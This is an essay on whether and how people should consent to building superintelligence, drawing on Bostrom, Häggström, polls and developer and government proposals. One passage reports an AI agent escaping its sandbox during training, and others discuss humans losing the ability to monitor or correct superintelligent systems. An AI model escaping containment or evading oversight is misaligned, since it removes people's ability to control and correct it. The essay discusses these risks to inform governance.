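A heart patient decides for herself whether to have an operation. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out this choice. He thought it assumes that the patient's preferences don't matter and that a social planner adding up years of life will set the date of the surgery. People also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as vague support for going faster, despite its caveats.

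Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that one can still analyse the options to help her make it. Similarly, he thinks one can work out the consequences of launching early or late without taking a view on who should choose. He added that the process actually used to decide probably won't be the most legitimate one available.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, since a surgeon who tells a patient her odds hasn't decided for her. But the surgeon still needs the patient's consent, however good the odds are. So if building superintelligence is like surgery, a favourable calculation is a reason to ask people for their consent but can't replace it.

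Their answers could change the result greatly. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 20% risk, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and these people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

Other people's preferences are also easy to misjudge. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. Bostrom uses the study to argue that long life stays valuable in old age, but it is equally good evidence against deciding on old people's behalf.

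Surgery also differs from superintelligence in that the patient can refuse the next operation. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that legislatures can safely delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor them and take the power back. Rost argues that if a superintelligence were given limited authority to govern, the usual checks would weaken together, since each relies on people being able to judge what the system is doing. Even if a superintelligence didn't govern anyone, people who agreed to one they couldn't later correct would be giving up the power to change their minds.

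### The old, the ill and the young

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. The table uses his simple formula to show the highest risk of universal death at which launching now would still raise life expectancy, for people with different amounts of life left.

| Years left without superintelligence | If success gives 1,400 years | If success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
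| 5 | 99.6% | 80% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33% |
| 70 | 95% | 22% |

If success brought 1,400 years of life, age would hardly affect how much risk a person could accept. With a smaller gain, a man with five years left could accept more than three times as much risk as a girl with 70, because she has far more ordinary life to lose in a disaster.

A man who will probably die within ten years has more to lose from delay than a healthy 20-year-old has to gain. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and that waiting ten years would cut the risk to 5%. The 20-year-old has a less than 1% chance of dying in that time, so waiting raises her chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to about 94%. If the man has a one-in-ten chance of surviving the decade, waiting lowers his from 80% to less than 10%. His loss is about five times her gain, so he is more affected as an individual.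 But people like him would have the larger combined stake only if they made up more than about a sixth of the population.

Giving the decision to "the most affected" therefore doesn't settle who should decide. People who focus on disaster will think the young are most affected, while those who focus on delay will think the dying are. People may also choose for their family's sake. A grandfather may prefer to wait because of his grandchildren, though Bostrom suggests that young people's wish for their parents to live would roughly offset such preferences.

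Bostrom also argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, it should favour an earlier launch, because people who are sick or poor have less to lose and, on average, less time to wait. For the poor, the argument depends on everyone getting the new medicine. Someone who can't afford today's drugs has reason to doubt that would happen, and might want a binding promise of access before agreeing to share the risk.

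The dying have a strong claim to take risks with their own lives. Few people would stop a man with terminal cancer from trying a drug that might kill him. But if the drug might also kill a teenager on another continent, he has no right to accept that risk for her, and she doesn't make him ill by refusing it. His illness is still a reason to keep any delay in deploying superintelligence as short as safety allows, and to spend much more on medical research in the meantime.

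### Whether a majority can accept the risk

The mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. The family would refuse, but the driver did ask them. Häggström observes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has asked hardly any of the world's eight billion people whether he may risk their lives. Bostrom could answer that the taxi is taking a dying passenger to hospital. That would make jumping more reasonable, but the driver should still ask, because the other passengers might not want to take the risk.

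It is difficult to decide what to do when the people affected disagree. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Häggström asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" rather than unanimity, because giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban. He criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent at all. In his 2025 paper, Häggström had called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it.

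Suppose 60% of the world's people voted to launch a superintelligence that had a 10% chance of killing everyone. More than three billion others would then face that risk despite having voted against it.

Majorities impose deadly risks on minorities. Elected governments set speed limits, license chemical plants and go to war, and other people would die if a minority could always stop them. But part of the reason for accepting majority rule is that those who lose an ordinary vote can campaign to reverse it. If a superintelligence caused human extinction, nobody would be left to campaign or to compensate. Those who voted against deploying it also couldn't be exempted from the risk.

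Two of the conditions suggested earlier for overriding the 200 hospital patients are useful here too. The deployer must have tried every other safeguard, and nobody can face an extreme risk. If a few more years of research would cut the danger from 10% to 5%, waiting is an untried safeguard, and a vote to launch anyway would be unfair to the minority, however large the majority. A vote to accept a one-in-a-million risk, once further research had stopped helping, would be much easier to defend. A majority's agreement therefore seems necessary, but the risk must also be low.

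People will disagree about how low the risk of extinction must be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept in return for AI's benefits their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström declines to give a figure, but thinks his own is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, since 0.98³⁵ is just under one half. Voters would have to be told the total risk of the series of releases they were approving, not just the risk of the next one.

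A majority can also be unfair to the ill by refusing to launch. Bostrom worries that if healthy people always made the decision, each generation might leave the launch to the next. His formula supports this worry, because if the risk fell by a tenth each year, a healthy 30-year-old with a 0.2% yearly chance of dying would do better to wait another year whenever the risk was above about 1%. A vote to wait should therefore expire after a few years, so that people who are dying can ask again with new evidence. They might lose every time, but the majority would have to keep giving its reasons.

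Children couldn't vote, although they make up about three in ten people alive and have the most years to lose. Under American research rules, parents may accept a serious risk for a child only if no alternative offers a better balance of benefit and risk. By that standard, adults couldn't approve a dangerous launch on behalf of healthy children who would be safer waiting, but waiting might be more dangerous for a child with an incurable disease.

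In principle, a random sample of 1,000 people could estimate the size of a worldwide majority to within about three percentage points, and organisers could give participants months to study the evidence. But no one has authorised such a sample to decide for everybody else, and some governments would not let their citizens take part freely. Häggström's elections would have more authority, although billions of people live in countries without competitive elections.

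### A demand for public support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". According to Rost, over 133,000 people have signed it, including leading AI researchers.

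The two conditions sensibly divide the question between scientists, who would judge whether anyone could control the system, and the public, who would judge whether to build it. Neither could approve it alone, much as Finland's nuclear waste site needs both the town's agreement and the regulator's inspection. The Statement also puts the burden of proof on the developers, since the ban would stay in place until they met both conditions.

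It covers development as well as deployment, which seems right for superintelligence. A triage tool can't hurt patients until a hospital uses it, but a sufficiently capable AI might escape from the company training it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent got out of a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to contain it. If that can happen during training, asking people for permission only before the finished system is released could be too late.

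The Statement's weakness is that it doesn't define "strong public buy-in" or say who would measure it. A developer could cite a billion users as evidence of buy-in, and an opponent could cite a hostile poll as evidence against it. The signatures are only a petition for a decision and can't settle the matter, since they come from about one person in 60,000, all of whom chose to sign.

Polls are better evidence of what the public thinks, at least in the United States. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

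These results make it hard to claim that Americans have agreed to superintelligence, but they don't amount to a refusal. A heart patient may be very concerned about her operation and still consent to it. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a six-month pause or a permanent ban, and neither question offered a specific choice. The pollsters didn't first explain the risks and alternatives, as a doctor would have to, and respondents knew their answers would have no effect. All of them were also in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

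A poll in favour of superintelligence would have the same defects. If 73% of Americans said they were excited about it, OpenAI still wouldn't have their permission, let alone anyone else's. The people who want to impose the risk have to show they have permission, so unclear polls count against going ahead.

### What developers and governments offer

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

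They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's record on a closely related measure and offered to work on shared ones, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits. It covers only the first stage of training. A later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches models to do things such as write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable.

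The choice of measure is mostly a technical question, and the two companies are right to argue about it in public. How far AI should be allowed to exceed people is a question of values. OpenAI agrees and says society must decide. But according to Constantin, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. It also doesn't explain how society would decide, and it gives people who oppose the first limit no way to vote against it.

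Anthropic has also offered some restraint. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI the same day OpenAI made its proposal. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company chose both periods and can presumably change them.

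The American government's main initiative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is about AI in general, because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

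Outside auditors could greatly help people decide whether to accept a risk, if the companies let them publish what they find. But an auditor checks whether a company follows its rules, and doesn't ask the public whether the rules are acceptable. Only Americans can vote against the politicians who negotiated the Accord, but a disaster would also kill people in other countries.

None of these offers lets affected people decide. On the Democracy Levels scale, they are at level 0, where the organisation decides alone, or at most level 1, where it listens when it wants to. OpenAI's proposal comes closest to being useful, because it would set a series of agreed limits, and companies could ask for permission before passing each one. Independent experts could report on the risk, and legislatures or citizens' assemblies in many countries could then decide whether to let the companies continue. The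 companies would have to agree beforehand to stop if the answer was no.

### If one developer holds back

Developers have a reply to all of this, which is that stopping on their own would achieve nothing:

1. If one developer holds back, another will build superintelligence almost as soon.
2. The other developer will be no more careful, and no more willing to ask the public.
3. So one developer's restraint doesn't give the public the decision, but only hands it to a competitor.

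OpenAI gives a version of this argument for its shared limits, which it says are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The first premise is plausible. Bostrom says it is unclear which company is ahead, and any lead is a few months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground, into military programmes, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. When Key Haven's voters objected to modified mosquitoes, the trial moved to other islands. If one country's voters refused superintelligence, the work could also move elsewhere, but unlike in Key Haven, those voters would still bear the risk.

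But the argument works only if rivals are nearly certain to carry on. Suppose the leading developer's system has a 20% chance of killing everyone and its rival's would have a 30% chance. If the rival is sure to continue, the leader raises the danger from 20% to 30% by stopping. If the chance that the rival will stop too is more than one in three, stopping lowers the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for limits on the same day, so each has some reason to think the other might agree. Every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, the race continues even though none of them wants it.

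Developers can show some restraint without any agreement. OpenAI paused in September, though it says this hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic paused too. Bostrom thinks a leading developer that uses up its lead on extra safety work is one of the less risky kinds of pause, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. If most of the safety gains come soon after the system exists, even three months could help a great deal, though that wouldn't be long enough to consult people worldwide.

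The argument also doesn't show that people have consented. A surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient just because a worse surgeon is waiting. If the worse surgeon will operate regardless, the patient might well choose the better one, but she should hear about both and choose for herself. A developer that believes it is in the better surgeon's position could publish its evidence about its rivals and ask governments to decide whether it should continue.

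The competition argument therefore supports a common rule much better than it supports leaving the decision to whichever company is ahead. It wouldn't have to cover every country at first. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to arrive, the two governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and have inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. That could give people time to learn about the risks and, where their governments allowed it, vote on them.

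He also fears that a global ban might become permanent, or that enforcing it might lead to a worldwide tyranny. An expiry date would reduce the first danger, since governments would have to agree again to extend the ban. The second is harder to reduce, because inspectors would need considerable powers to find hidden data centres, and the people they inspect would need some way to hold them to account.
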